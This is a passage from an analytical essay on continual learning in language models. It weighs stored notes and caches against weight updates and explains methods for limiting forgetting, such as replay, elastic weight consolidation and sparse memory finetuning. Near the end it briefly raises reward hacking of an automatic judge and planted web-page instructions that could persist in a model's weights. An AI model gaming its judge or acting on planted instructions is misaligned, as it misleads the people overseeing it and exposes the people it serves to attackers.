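| None | 3.9 TB |
| Half a byte per number | 1.0 TB |
| Full history in one layer out of four | about 1.0 TB |
| Both of these | about 0.25 TB |
| 576 numbers per layer | 1.1 TB |
| A trained cache the size of 2,048 tokens | 0.0007 TB |

The last row, Cartridges, is a much more drastic kind of compression. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington et al., 2026) applied it to a collection of company filings that grew to about 37 million tokens. The model wrote 8,192 questions and answers about the collection, and training then adjusted a cache of 2,048 tokens until the model could answer in the same way with only the cache as context. This reduces the collection by a factor of about 18,000. But the collection had some 3,000 filings, so there were fewer than three questions per filing on average, and most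 of the details can't have survived.

Patel objects that a cache can't scale if it keeps growing as the model learns from more users. He is clearly right about millions of users, but the table suggests that storing one worker's six months is manageable, though expensive, since 0.25 TB fits on four chips. It is less clear that a model could make good use of the 12 million tokens in that cache.

### Where rewriting the prompt stopped working

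Harrington and colleagues wanted to know which kinds of change a model can handle through better context and which require training. They gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, tasks that arrived in stages and compared eight ways of carrying what it learned into the next stage:

- GEPA rewrites the model's instructions, tries out the new versions and keeps the best. ACE maintains a playbook of notes by adding and dropping entries. Neither changes the weights.
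- SFT is ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers. SDFT adds the model's own previous version as a teacher, so that it doesn't move too far from what it knew.
- GRPO and SDPO are forms of reinforcement learning that compare several attempts at the same problem.
- Cartridges trains a compact cache. In-place TTT adjusts some of the weights as the model reads an input and undoes the adjustment before the next one.

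The first experiment had three stages of 500 examples each: choosing software tools, answering financial questions and answering biology questions. GEPA raised financial accuracy by almost 40% during the financial stage but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. ACE showed a similar pattern. The two compression methods learned little. Only SDFT finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

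GEPA lost the gain because it kept a single set of instructions and rewrote it for biology. A harness could have saved the financial version in a separate file and loaded it for financial questions. None of the eight methods could do this, and none searched a database. So the experiment is good evidence against repeatedly rewriting one prompt, but much weaker evidence against notes in general.

In the second experiment, the model had to learn facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026 without losing facts that stayed the same. Its answers scored from 0 to 1 based on how well their wording matched the right answer. GEPA did best on changed facts, reaching 0.24 by the third stage, but its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on stable facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO improved on changed facts by an average of 0.016, without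 a matching loss on stable ones.

An appendix weakens this result considerably. Many of the Wikipedia edits only changed the formatting or wording. When Harrington and colleagues removed these and gave credit for partly correct answers, the damage to stable facts largely vanished, and most methods scored about the same on changed facts as the untrained model. The exceptions were SDPO and GRPO, which reached about 0.22 in the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. Even this gain may not justify training, since a model that can look up São Paulo's twin cities doesn't have to memorise them.

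Notes did worst in the third experiment. The model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Training covered 2015 to 2020 in order, with about 500 reports per year. The untrained model was right about half the time. GEPA and ACE did worse on later years than on the years they had learned from, and GEPA mostly wrote generic advice about financial analysis. SDFT's accuracy rose to about 62% on later years, while Cartridges stayed between 55% and 58% on both past and future years.

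This makes sense if no single report contains a lesson worth writing down but a weak pattern runs through thousands of them. Training can add up many tiny adjustments, while a note has to state the pattern. But Harrington and colleagues held back only 50 reports per year for testing, and fewer future years remained to test on at each stage. With one year left, 62% is 31 reports out of 50, and coin flips would score at least that high about 6% of the time.

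The last experiment used chains of tasks in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to an email. With an ACE playbook, the larger Qwen-32B completed 46.5% of three-step chains, up from 32.4%. Qwen3-8B completed none before fine-tuning and 40% afterward. These results don't allow a fair comparison of notes and weights, because the models were different sizes and the small one trained on more than a thousand successful runs by a larger model, whereas the playbook came from 25 to 30 chains. Harrington and colleagues also held back no separate chains for testing the playbook. Still, a modest amount of experience seems to have produced useful notes.

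Every system did badly on ten-step chains. Harrington and colleagues attribute this to the growing history, and point out that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with room for a million tokens, did worse than DeepSeek V3.2 with room for 128,000. But ordinary mistakes would produce much the same decline. DeepSeek completed 70% of the one-step Gmail tasks. If it had a 70% chance at every step, whatever the length of the history, its success on longer chains would be

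0.7³ ≈ 34%, 0.7⁵ ≈ 17%, 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3%

and it actually achieved 30%, 23% and 0%. With only 30 chains at each length, these are close enough that the experiment doesn't need forgetting to explain it.

Harrington and colleagues conclude that prompt-based methods are insufficient in most of these settings. They warn that larger models, or models that reason before answering, may behave differently. This caveat is important because a model has to work out what its failures have in common before it can write a useful note about them.

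### Stronger models and longer sequences

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models in six areas, including programming, forecasting disease outbreaks and poker. Each area has a sequence of problems that share some hidden structure. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database whose columns have obscure names and whose prices are in cents in some tables and dollars in others. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it makes fewer. Halfway through, the table names change, so part of what the agent has learned is wrong.

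Every system also attempts each problem with no memory of the others. The measure of learning is

gain = (score with memory − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has a gain of 15 ÷ 60, or 25%. That is about what the best system achieved. Two of the models ran with several kinds of memory, which allows a fairer comparison than the overall ranking:

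| Memory | Gain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gain, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 20.1% ± 9.1 |
| Coding harness with automatic summaries | 23.9% ± 5.7 | 14.6% |
| Mem0, which retrieves the ten most relevant memories | not tested | 20.2% ± 5.9 |
| Notepad that the model rewrites | 18.2% ± 3.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 |
| ACE playbook | not tested | 8.6% ± 2.5 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems. It clearly beat the notepad, but with GPT-5.4 it only tied with Mem0, and with Sonnet it was barely ahead of the coding harness, Claude Code. On Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, where the figures differ slightly, Sonnet scores 24.1% with either plain context or Claude Code. The sequences are also at most tens of problems long, which suits plain context, because notes are most useful when the history no longer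 fits in the context window.

Agents often formed a wrong belief early and stuck to it when feedback contradicted it. Writing the belief in a notepad could make this worse, because the model read it again at every step. The notepad helped Sonnet carry knowledge across changes such as the renamed tables, but Sonnet adapted to the new conditions less well with it than with plain context. In the task on studies of disease, no system learned much, apparently because accidental correlations misled the agents. Experts had considered the underlying pattern learnable, so the agents seem to have lacked the judgement to find it, and better memory would not have supplied that.

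*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) reports a longer run, on 120 professional tasks with five assignments each. In one task, the agent maintains a processor design. It first works out which bug fixes affect the company's chip, later adapts and tests them, and finally documents the faults for customers. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, worked through all 120 tasks in one sequence and carried its notes and skills from each task to the next. When the agent had one chance to revise failed work after feedback, the run took 59 hours of running time and cost about $720. The agent passed 47.7% of the assignments and passed all five in 28 tasks.

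Opus 5's success rate fell from 86% on first assignments to 23% on fifth ones. This drop doesn't necessarily show a failure to build on experience, because an agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next, and passing requires meeting every item on a checklist that averages 27 items. Opus 5 passed 70% of the fifth assignments it reached, although their checklists were the longest. The exam's creators acknowledge that nobody ran the agent with its memory reset before each task, so we don't know how much the notes helped.

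Results on the exam depend heavily on the harness. Six models each ran in two harnesses, and when they could revise their work, they passed an average of 28.2% of assignments in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. The harnesses differ in more than their memory, but the gap suggests that one badly designed system is a poor basis for judging what notes can do.

### Whether the compression has to be in the weights

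Patel's deeper objection to long contexts is about generalisation. He argues that when people learn, they compress what happened, which helps them see what different cases have in common. He compares a model's use of its context to the memory of the few people who can recall random tables of numbers years later. A model with 12 million tokens of podcast editing in its window might be able to quote every correction Patel ever made and still be unable to predict which edits he would like.

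Compression could help an agent handle cases it hasn't seen. Suppose it has seen 1,000 pairs of numbers that follow the rule y = 3x + 2. It can store all the pairs, or just the 3 and the 2. With the rule, it can work out y for any x, not only for those in the 1,000 pairs. If it has too little room to store all the pairs, it has to look for the rule.

But a note can contain the rule too. "Open with the guest's most surprising claim" compresses many corrections without changing the model's weights. Patel's argument therefore also requires that some lessons can't be put into words. His example of the saxophone students is meant to show this, and the company reports are the closest case in these experiments. Even there, Cartridges did better on future years than the methods that wrote text, and it left the model's own weights frozen. If the result holds up, it supports compressing lessons through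 training, but the compressed lesson can be stored in a small file separate from the model.

Patel also says that humans don't learn by adding to a separate, growing store. Neuroscience only partly supports him. Park (2026), in *Hippocampal Explicit Memory Is the Cornerstone for AGI*, compares training language models to forming habits, which takes many repetitions. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, can record an event after one exposure, and Park thinks AI needs an equivalent. So people do have a fast store alongside a slow one, but the hippocampus stores events by strengthening connections between neurons, which doesn't much resemble keeping a transcript.

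*When Memories Get Good* predicts that ordinary notes and retrieval will become quite useful as a form of continual learning over 2026 and 2027, without a theoretical breakthrough, because newer models are better at ignoring irrelevant notes and finding details in long contexts. If so, a weak result with one year's models is little evidence of how well notes will work with the next year's. But the prediction is only that notes will be useful, which they could be without ever making an agent as good as an experienced employee.

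Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, propose combining stored memory with training. In their design, the agent learns quickly from stored experience while it works, and occasional training moves the general lessons into the weights. They argue that a memory store on its own must either keep growing or discard information that may matter later, and that a frozen model can't adapt to fundamental changes in its work. Frequent training on its own risks catastrophic forgetting. The paper proposes a framework but reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how much the occasional training would add.

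A direct test would put three identical copies of one strong model in the same job for six months and give them all the same corrections. One copy would lose its memory every day. Another would have the best notes and retrieval anyone can build, and the third would have the same notes plus regular training on its experience, with the same total spending on computation. Every month, each copy would edit episodes on subjects new to all of them, and Patel would count the corrections each one needed without knowing which copy had done the editing.

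If the copy with notes needed no more corrections in the sixth month than the copy that also trained, notes would be enough for that job. If the copy with notes stopped improving after a few weeks while the other continued, Patel would be right that something has to go into the weights. If the two differed only on material close to what they had already seen, training would have helped the model remember without helping it generalise. The answer might vary by job, so the test would need repeating in work such as insurance, where more of the knowledge is already in writing. It would also need several copies of each kind, since Asawa and colleagues ran most of their systems five times on each task and the uncertainty was still up to nine points in either direction.

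## Can a deployed model's weights be updated without losing what it knew?

If a developer trained a model every week on Patel's corrections, the lessons could build up in its weights. The same training could also make the model worse at Spanish or arithmetic, because a podcaster's corrections give it no practice at either. Several methods published since 2025 greatly reduce this damage, though mostly in models far smaller than the ones people use at work. Developers would still have to decide which lessons are worth learning and check a model that keeps changing.

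### How one task overwrites another

Suppose a network has three weights, s, a and b, which all start at 0. On task A it outputs s + a, and the right answer is 4. On task B it outputs s + b, and the right answer is 10. The two tasks share only the weight s.

Training on task A raises s and a equally, because they have the same effect on the output. It stops at s = 2 and a = 2. When training on task B begins, the output is 2, which is 8 too low. Training raises s and b by 4 each, to s = 6 and b = 4. The network now gets task B right, but on task A it outputs 6 + 2 = 8 instead of 4.

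The network could have got both tasks right with s = 2, a = 2 and b = 8. Training on task B didn't find these values because the data contained no examples of task A, so the training loss didn't include the errors that changing s caused on task A. A language model has billions of weights that are shared between tasks, as s is. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) points out that every weight in a transformer's ordinary feed-forward layers takes part in processing every token, so a change that teaches one fact can affect the response to any text.

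Some of the damage is easier to repair than test scores suggest. According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the blog Infinite Faculty, several studies found that a network's early layers often still hold what is needed for an old task, and that retraining only the output layers restores the ability fairly easily. In the example, a never changed, and lowering it from 2 to −2 would repair task A. But someone has to notice the damage and have examples of task A to repair it with.

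### Replaying old data and protecting old weights

The brain's fast store, the hippocampus, may help people avoid this problem. The Infinite Faculty essay describes a theory in which the cortex learns gradually from what the hippocampus has stored, mixed in with other experiences. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) adds that the transfer into long-term memory has two phases. One begins during or soon after the event, even while the person is awake, and the other is replay, largely during sleep.

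Replay in machine learning copies the mixing by adding old examples to the new training data, so that moving s too far for task B causes errors on task A. This works well even in fairly large models. Hou and colleagues describe an experiment in which models of 405 million and 10 billion weights learned from new text and still did almost as well on the original kind. The training used a small share of old data and a suitable schedule of step sizes.

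But replay needs the old data, which someone who downloads a model usually doesn't have. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that the amount to rehearse also grows with the model's experience. A modern model has been through several rounds of training, and the developer has to preserve the results of each. If the old data includes customers' conversations, the developer has to keep them for as long as it wants to replay them.

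Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, does without the old data. It adds a penalty to the error on the new task, so that training minimises

L(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

- L(θ) is the error on the new task, and θ stands for all the weights together.
- θᵢ is the current value of weight number i, and θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of the old task.
- Fᵢ measures how much the old task depends on that weight. It is the average squared slope of the model's log-probabilities on the old task as the weight changes, a quantity called Fisher information.
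- λ sets how strongly the penalty counts against the new task, and Σ adds up the penalties for all the weights.

In the three-weight network, F is 1 for s and a but 0 for b, because b has no effect on task A. Training on task B now penalizes changes to s but not to b, so it ends at s = 2 and b = 8, and the network gets both tasks right.

If no setting of the weights suits both tasks, the penalty only lets the developer choose how to divide the error between them. Suppose s is the network's only weight, task A needs s = 4 and task B needs s = 10. If the error on task B is half the squared difference between s and 10, λ = 1 gives s = 7, which is wrong by 3 on both tasks. Raising λ to 5 gives s = 5, which is wrong by 1 on task A and by 5 on task B.

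Training a network for a long time can also make it worse at learning anything new, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. Continual backpropagation, which Sutton expects to solve forgetting, was originally meant to address this separate problem. It repeatedly resets a few of the least useful units to random values, so the network always has some units ready to learn. According to the Infinite Faculty essay, loss of plasticity is less serious than it first seemed, because two standard techniques, layer normalisation and weight decay, substantially reduce it.

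Forgetting and a declining ability to learn may have a common cause. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) derives how learning from one token changes a model's prediction of another. When that change is harmful, the model forgets, either in one sharp conflict or gradually. Over a long period, the same updates also change the network so that later learning signals pass through it less well.

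### Changing only the slots that a fact uses

Researchers usually compare new methods with two standard ones. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Where a layer multiplies its input by a table of weights W, it now uses

W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With 16 columns in B and 16 rows in A, the adapter has about 131,000, or less than 1% as many. But the adapter still acts on every token, so it can interfere with old abilities too.

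Lin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tried to find the equivalent of b in a real model. They built a language model with 1.3 billion weights in its standard form and replaced one feed-forward layer with a table of a million memory slots, of which each token reads only 128 at most. Sparse memory fine-tuning then handles each batch of new text in three steps:

1. Count how often the batch reads each slot.
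2. Give each slot a score that is high if this batch reads it often and ordinary text rarely does.
3. Train the few hundred or few thousand slots with the highest scores, and freeze everything else.

The score is a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

(slot's share of the batch's reads) × log[(N + 1) ÷ (n + 1)]

N is the number of batches of ordinary text in the comparison (1,000), and n is how many of them read the slot. Suppose two slots each receive 1% of the reads. If all 1,000 ordinary batches also read the first slot, perhaps because it helps with grammar, its score is 0.01 × log(1) = 0. If only nine read the second, its score is 0.01 × log(100.1), or about 0.046, so it is far more likely to be trained.

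Lin and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, changing 500 slots at each step. They then tested it on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions it had not trained on. Its score fell by 11%, compared with 71% after LoRA and 89% after full fine-tuning, even though it had learned the new facts at least as well as with those methods. It also forgot much less than with the other two methods in a second test, which used 1,824 Wikipedia passages.

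The model had less old knowledge to lose than these percentages suggest. In runs where the training steps were too small to change much, the standard model scored only about 0.14 out of 1 on Natural Questions. The difference between the methods is still large, but the abilities protected in the experiment were rather weak.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that searching stored documents already works well for facts. They want coding agents to improve with experience, but they left such skills and larger models to future work. Skills may be harder to isolate than facts. Changing as few as 25 slots let the model answer a question about the name of the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp*. Knowing how to open a podcast clip might depend on slots that the model uses for all kinds of writing, and this method freezes those slots.

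Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, added memory slots to an existing model, Qwen2.5, with half a billion weights. They trained it on 60,000 medical exam questions with four options each, and tested its old abilities on general trivia and ordinary text:

| Method | Medical exam, correct | Trivia, correct | Perplexity on ordinary text (lower is better) |
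|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Sparse memory | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

Sparse memory protected the old abilities here too, but the model learned only about half as much as it did with LoRA, whereas Lin and colleagues found that it learned just as much. For each percentage point gained on the medical exam, the model lost about 1.7 points on trivia with full fine-tuning, about 1.4 with LoRA and about 0.2 with sparse memory.

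The results also depended on how the memory was installed. When Gupta and colleagues replaced existing layers with the slots instead of adding the slots alongside them, the model lost 5 to 8 points on trivia and gained only about 1 on the exam. They describe the study as work in progress. They didn't separate the effect of the sparse updates from that of the general training that installed the memory, and they didn't test coding, multi-step reasoning or instruction following.

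### Forgetting that comes from the optimizer

An optimizer is the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights. *A Deafening Silence* (October 2026) traces much of the forgetting to how Adam, a common optimizer, treats words that don't appear in the new data.

When a model trains on Korean text, each step slightly lowers the probability of tokens that occur only in English. The push on each absent token is tiny, but it always goes in the same direction. Adam scales every push by its usual size:

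change = step size × average push ÷ √(average squared push)

If the push is 0.001 every time, the fraction is 0.001 ÷ √0.000001 = 1, the same as if the push were 1 every time. Adam therefore turns a long series of tiny pushes into full-sized changes, and the weights that produce English words drift.

A small change to the optimizer removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting without using old data or reducing what the model learned. This held for models from 160 million to 12 billion weights, well beyond the size Lin and colleagues tested. In one experiment with Korean, combining the change with replay removed about 80% of the forgetting. Repairing the drifted weights after training recovered less than 5%, so the optimizer has to prevent this damage during training.

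The remedy should help most when the new data omits much of the vocabulary, as a podcaster's corrections would, since they contain little Spanish or computer code. Lin and colleagues had noticed a related effect. Sparse memory fine-tuning caused even less forgetting when they replaced Adam with plain gradient descent, which doesn't rescale the pushes.

### Layers that learn at different speeds

Behrouz and colleagues, primarily affiliated with Google, want models with no sharp division between training and use. In a standard transformer, the attention layers adapt to every new token, while the feed-forward layers never change after training. Their Hope model adds a range between these extremes, using a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different intervals.

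Each block keeps its weights fixed for C tokens, adds up the corrections computed from those tokens, and then applies them at once. Suppose C is 500 for one block, 2,000 for a second and 8,000 for a third. Over 8,000 tokens, the first block updates 16 times, the second four times and the third once. If a fast block overwrites something, a slower one may still hold it, and some of it can return through the fast block's starting values.

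The team fitted these blocks to Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights and continued their training on 15 billion tokens. In one experiment, a model studied two languages with few speakers, Manchu and Kalamang, and then translated phrases into English. When an ordinary model studied the languages one after the other in its context, its scores fell almost to the level it reached without studying them. A version with three extra levels of memory almost matched the ordinary model's scores from studying each language separately. Hope also did better than elastic weight consolidation at learning new categories of text in sequence.

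The experiment shows that the blocks keep more than one crowded context does. It doesn't show that a job needs them, because the model learned only two languages in sequence, and a harness could have stored the lessons for each language separately and loaded the set it needed. The design can also do worse than a standard transformer. The team trained complete Hope models from scratch, with up to 1.3 billion weights, and on one test of finding a random identifier in 16,000 tokens of text, Hope succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 41% for a standard transformer.

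Behrouz and colleagues state that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general. They attribute it to compression, since a network of limited size has to lose something to make room for new information. A larger network can postpone this, as the extra weight b did in the small example.

### Turning a text into weights

Test-time training uses weight changes to deal with a long context. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, have a model keep practising next-token prediction on whatever it is reading. After every 1,000 tokens or so, it updates some of its weights:

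new weights = old weights − step size × average slope of the prediction error

The attention layers cover only the latest 8,000 tokens, so information from earlier tokens has to be stored mainly in the updated weights. To protect old knowledge, the method updates weights only in the last quarter of the network, where each block also has a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed. Before deployment, an outer round of training chooses starting weights that perform well after such updates.

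With 3 billion weights and 128,000 tokens of context, the model predicted the text of books slightly better than a transformer with full attention, and ran 2.7 times as fast. Most of its advantage in prediction came early in the text, but it still roughly matched the transformer by the end, despite having discarded most of the text's key-value cache. But when it had to find a number hidden in 128,000 tokens, it succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 86% for full attention.

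So a model that learned Patel's corrections this way might pick up his general style but forget a sponsor's name. We don't know whether even the style would last, because the model starts each document with the same weights. The main experiments measure how well it uses one text, rather than what it accumulates over months or how well it keeps its older abilities.

Updating weights while reading takes many steps. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), from the Japanese company Sakana AI, trains a second network to do the job in one. This network, called a hypernetwork, reads a document and directly outputs a LoRA adapter:

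adapted weights = original weights + H(document)

where H is the hypernetwork. Its training data consists of many documents with questions and answers about each, and it learns to produce adapters that let the main model answer without the document in its context. The goal is the same as in the self-distillation that Patel discussed, but most of the training happens once, in advance, instead of again for each document. The original weights stay as they were, so removing the adapter restores the old model completely. An adapter can still distort unrelated answers while it is in use.

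*Internalizer* (October 2026) applied the idea to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights, about 20 times as many as any earlier target for this kind of method. With an adapter made from a document of up to 4,096 tokens, the model's first choice for the next token was right 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. This is the most relevant result here for models of the size people use.

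The test was easy, though, because the model had to reproduce the document and at each step received the correct text up to that point. Even so, it would get about 620 tokens wrong in a full-length document. The paper presents the system as a basis for further work, and its next step is to measure how much the adapters help with real tasks.

Six months of work, assumed earlier to be 12 million tokens, would also produce about 2,900 adapters of this kind. Unless someone finds a way to merge them, the harness would have to choose which ones to load for each task, which is the same search problem it has with notes.

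### Letting the model write its own training data

A document needs some preparation before it makes good training data, and a record of a week's work needs much more. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduces SEAL, a method in which the model does this preparation. For each task, the model writes a "self-edit" of training examples and settings, such as the size of the training steps. Software trains a separate copy of the model on each self-edit and tests the copy. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write self-edits like those whose copies answered correctly.

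In one experiment, a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion weights had to learn new tasks from a few examples. It wrote 15 self-edits for each training task. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of its self-edits for unfamiliar tasks led to a correct answer, up from 20%. So a small model can get much better at choosing how to train itself. But the success rate measures only performance on the new task, so a self-edit could count as a success even if it made the model worse at everything else.

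*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) continued the work with Qwen3-8B. It notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that gathers data or rewrites the harness. Both studies limited self-edits to training data and settings because the wider set of possibilities is hard to search or evaluate.

SEAL also needs a correct answer to test each copy against. A podcast clip has no correct answer, so Patel would have to rate 15 versions of the editor to teach it one lesson. An automatic judge could replace him, but the model would then learn to score well with the judge rather than to edit well, much as Composer learned to avoid its penalty.

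### Whether researchers worked on the wrong problem

The Infinite Faculty essay argues that research on continual learning long focused on the wrong problems. Researchers trained small networks, sometimes with only a few layers, on long series of tasks and tried to stop them from forgetting earlier ones. Larger networks forget less, partly because different tasks change different weights, and broad earlier training reduces forgetting further.

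The essay's best evidence that a model can be updated without losing what it knew is the way language models are trained. A developer trains one on general text, then on selected text, then on examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning. If each stage wiped out what the model had learned in the one before, the result would be useless.

However, Hou and colleagues cite a study of models between 1 and 7 billion weights in which the larger ones forgot more during repeated fine-tuning. Perhaps the larger models had more ability to lose. Hou and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts, tends to cause less forgetting than training on text from elsewhere, because the model stays closer to its earlier behaviour.

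Developers can keep forgetting manageable when they train a model, but this is also weaker evidence about deployed models than it seems. Engineers choose the data for each stage, limit how far the model can change from its earlier version, and abandon runs that go wrong. A model that updates itself every night from one customer's work would have much less of this supervision.

According to the essay, the more important problem is getting each lesson to help with the others. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the earlier ones better too. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, yet they don't learn a new field as efficiently or reliably as that experience would suggest. This is close to Sutskever's complaint that models generalise poorly.

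A good test of whether a model gets better at learning would teach it 50 related skills in turn and count the corrections each one takes. If the fiftieth skill takes as many as the first, the model has not become better at learning, even if it has kept the earlier skills. Measuring how much an update erased would not show this.

The essay describes two ways forward. Combining notes, retrieval and occasional training of the weights may be enough, in which case the main obstacles are cost and engineering. Or models may need ways of learning that overlap at every timescale, as the brain's do, instead of one system for the current context and another for everything before it. Hope is an early attempt at this. The author also doubts that every goal requires continual learning, since language models seem to have produced new mathematical insights without it.

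### Choosing the lessons

A system that never forgets would also retain anything harmful it learned. In *What's so hard about continuous learning?*, software engineer Goedecke argues that changing a model's weights automatically is easy, but making the model better rather than worse is hard. Training currently needs people to notice when a run gets stuck or goes in the wrong direction. He expects a model that learns from all its inputs without such oversight to deteriorate.

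His main example is fine-tuning on a company's code, which many programmers in 2023 expected to give models a working knowledge of a codebase. He says the idea has largely fizzled out. If deliberate training on a codebase doesn't work reliably, he sees little reason to expect more from automatic training. His evidence is mostly that companies don't sell such a product, along with one forum discussion, so it can't show whether the method fails or just costs too much. Still, it counts against Greenblatt's expectation that simple fine-tuning would solve the problem with Patel's podcast job.

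Records of real work are also ambiguous. Patel may accept a clip without changes because he likes it or because he is in a hurry. He may reject one because the opening is slow or because the guest asked him to leave that subject out. View counts are unreliable too, since a famous guest can make a bad clip popular. Cursor can average out such noise over billions of tokens, but one podcaster has too little data to do that.

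Ren and colleagues offer a partial solution. They estimate whether learning from one example would improve a model's predictions on others, which could help a developer select useful experience for training. But somebody still has to supply examples of good work on the tasks the model should get better at.

Attackers could deliberately plant some of what a model learns. Today, a harmful instruction hidden in a web page works only if the model reading it already has access to something valuable. Goedecke points out that if the model also trains on the page, the attack could stay in its weights until someone gives the model access to a bank account months later.

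### Private data and separate versions

A model can sometimes reproduce text from its training data. *RADE* (2026), a November paper on running language models safely, recommends keeping recent facts, personal preferences and a company's own information outside the weights, where they are easy to delete. If a model that serves everyone were trained on Patel's unreleased interviews, another customer might be able to extract parts of them, and removing them would be difficult.

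Giving each customer a separate version limits who can extract the data, but it adds to the cost of running the model, as Patel's estimates of batching showed. The provider also has to store every version and track its history. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes this as especially hard for Hope, because almost all of its weights can change in a single session. The essay predicts that the first weight updates will be ones many users can share, such as updates about recent news.

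As some of Alexander's readers noted, a private version would also have to start again after every upgrade. The old model's adapter may not work on the new one, particularly if the design has changed. Goedecke compares this to hiring a new engineer every six months who is cleverer but knows nothing about the company. Keeping the original records and training the new model on them would help, but it would bring back the cost and privacy problem of replay.

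### Testing a model that keeps changing

*In-Cell Learning* (August 2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning in deployed models is the loss of certification, not the computing time. Safety tests, benchmark results, tests with other software and any approval from an outside body apply only to the old weights, so an update invalidates them.

A small update can affect a model's safety even if the update has nothing to do with safety. Hou and colleagues describe tests in which training models on a series of new tasks weakened their safety training, their ability to follow instructions, and their general abilities. So a developer who teaches a model to edit clips also has to check whether the training weakened any of these.

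Small risks also add up. If each weekly update has a 1% chance of breaking a safeguard, the chance that at least one update does so within a year is

1 − 0.99⁵² ≈ 41%

Testing can catch many of these failures, but it takes time. If a full safety review takes three weeks and the model changes every night, the version that passes will be 21 updates old by the time the review ends.

*In-Cell Learning* proposes a way for a model to keep learning without changing its released file, which stores each weight in 4 bits. The paper supports most of its argument with measurements and part of it with a proof, and it marks one step as still open. Even with the file unchanged, a model that has learned anything useful will answer some questions differently from the model that testers examined.

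*RADE* suggests updating the weights rarely and running regression tests on each new version to check that the model can still do what it did before. Patel's correction on Monday would go into a note immediately, but it would reach the weights only if it formed part of a stable pattern and the next version passed its tests. Like replay, regression tests protect only the abilities that somebody thought to include.

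## What interaction with the world adds

When Patel tells an agent that a clip starts too slowly, he has already worked out what went wrong, and the agent only has to remember it. People learn much of what they know at work without such a teacher, by trying something, seeing what happens and drawing their own conclusions. An agent can learn this way only if it can act.

### What a record leaves out

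Suppose an agent studies the records of 100 podcast clips. Clips that open with a laugh averaged 84,000 views and the others averaged 36,000, so the agent might conclude that laughs attract viewers. But suppose that every clip with a famous guest gets 100,000 views and every other clip gets 20,000, however it opens. The editors put a laugh at the start of 40 of the 50 clips with famous guests, but only 10 of the 50 others:

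with a laugh: (40 × 100,000 + 10 × 20,000) ÷ 50 = 84,000

without one: (10 × 100,000 + 40 × 20,000) ÷ 50 = 36,000

The laughs made no difference. The agent could find this out if the records name the guests and it thinks to check, but records rarely include everything that influenced the editors. An agent that publishes clips itself can toss a coin to choose each opening, and both averages would then be near 60,000.

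An agent that chooses which tests to run also needs fewer of them. Suppose a machine has 1,024 speed settings and jams above one of them. An agent that always tests the middle of the remaining range finds the limit in 10 tests. Ten results that somebody else recorded at random settings would still leave about 170 possible limits on average.

Acting also shows an agent the results of its own mistakes, which may be ones that no expert would make or write about. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), from researchers at Columbia University, Microsoft Research and Dartmouth College, measures how much a model can learn this way. In one of its experiments, a model with 7 billion weights did household chores in a text simulation. For example, it might go to a side table and read that there is a mug on it. The training had three steps:

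1. The model attempted each training task three times, and software recorded every situation, action and result.
2. The researchers removed most of the cases in which the result was easy to predict.
3. The model predicted the result of each remaining action. It earned a reward of 1 if its prediction was close enough in meaning to the real result, and 0 otherwise.

The model's success rate on test chores rose from 13.0% to 32.6%, although the training never rewarded it for finishing a chore. But when the researchers used the same records to train it to reproduce the exact wording of each result, its success rate fell to 2.8%.

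Ordinary reinforcement learning, which does reward finished chores, brought the model to 81.0%, or 87.9% when prediction training came first. Training the model to copy experts brought it to 82.5%. So in these simulated homes, learning what actions do was useful, but learning which results count as success helped much more. Prediction training produced smaller gains in a simulation of customer service, where it raised a different model's success rate from 31.9% to 38.8%.

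### Games without instructions

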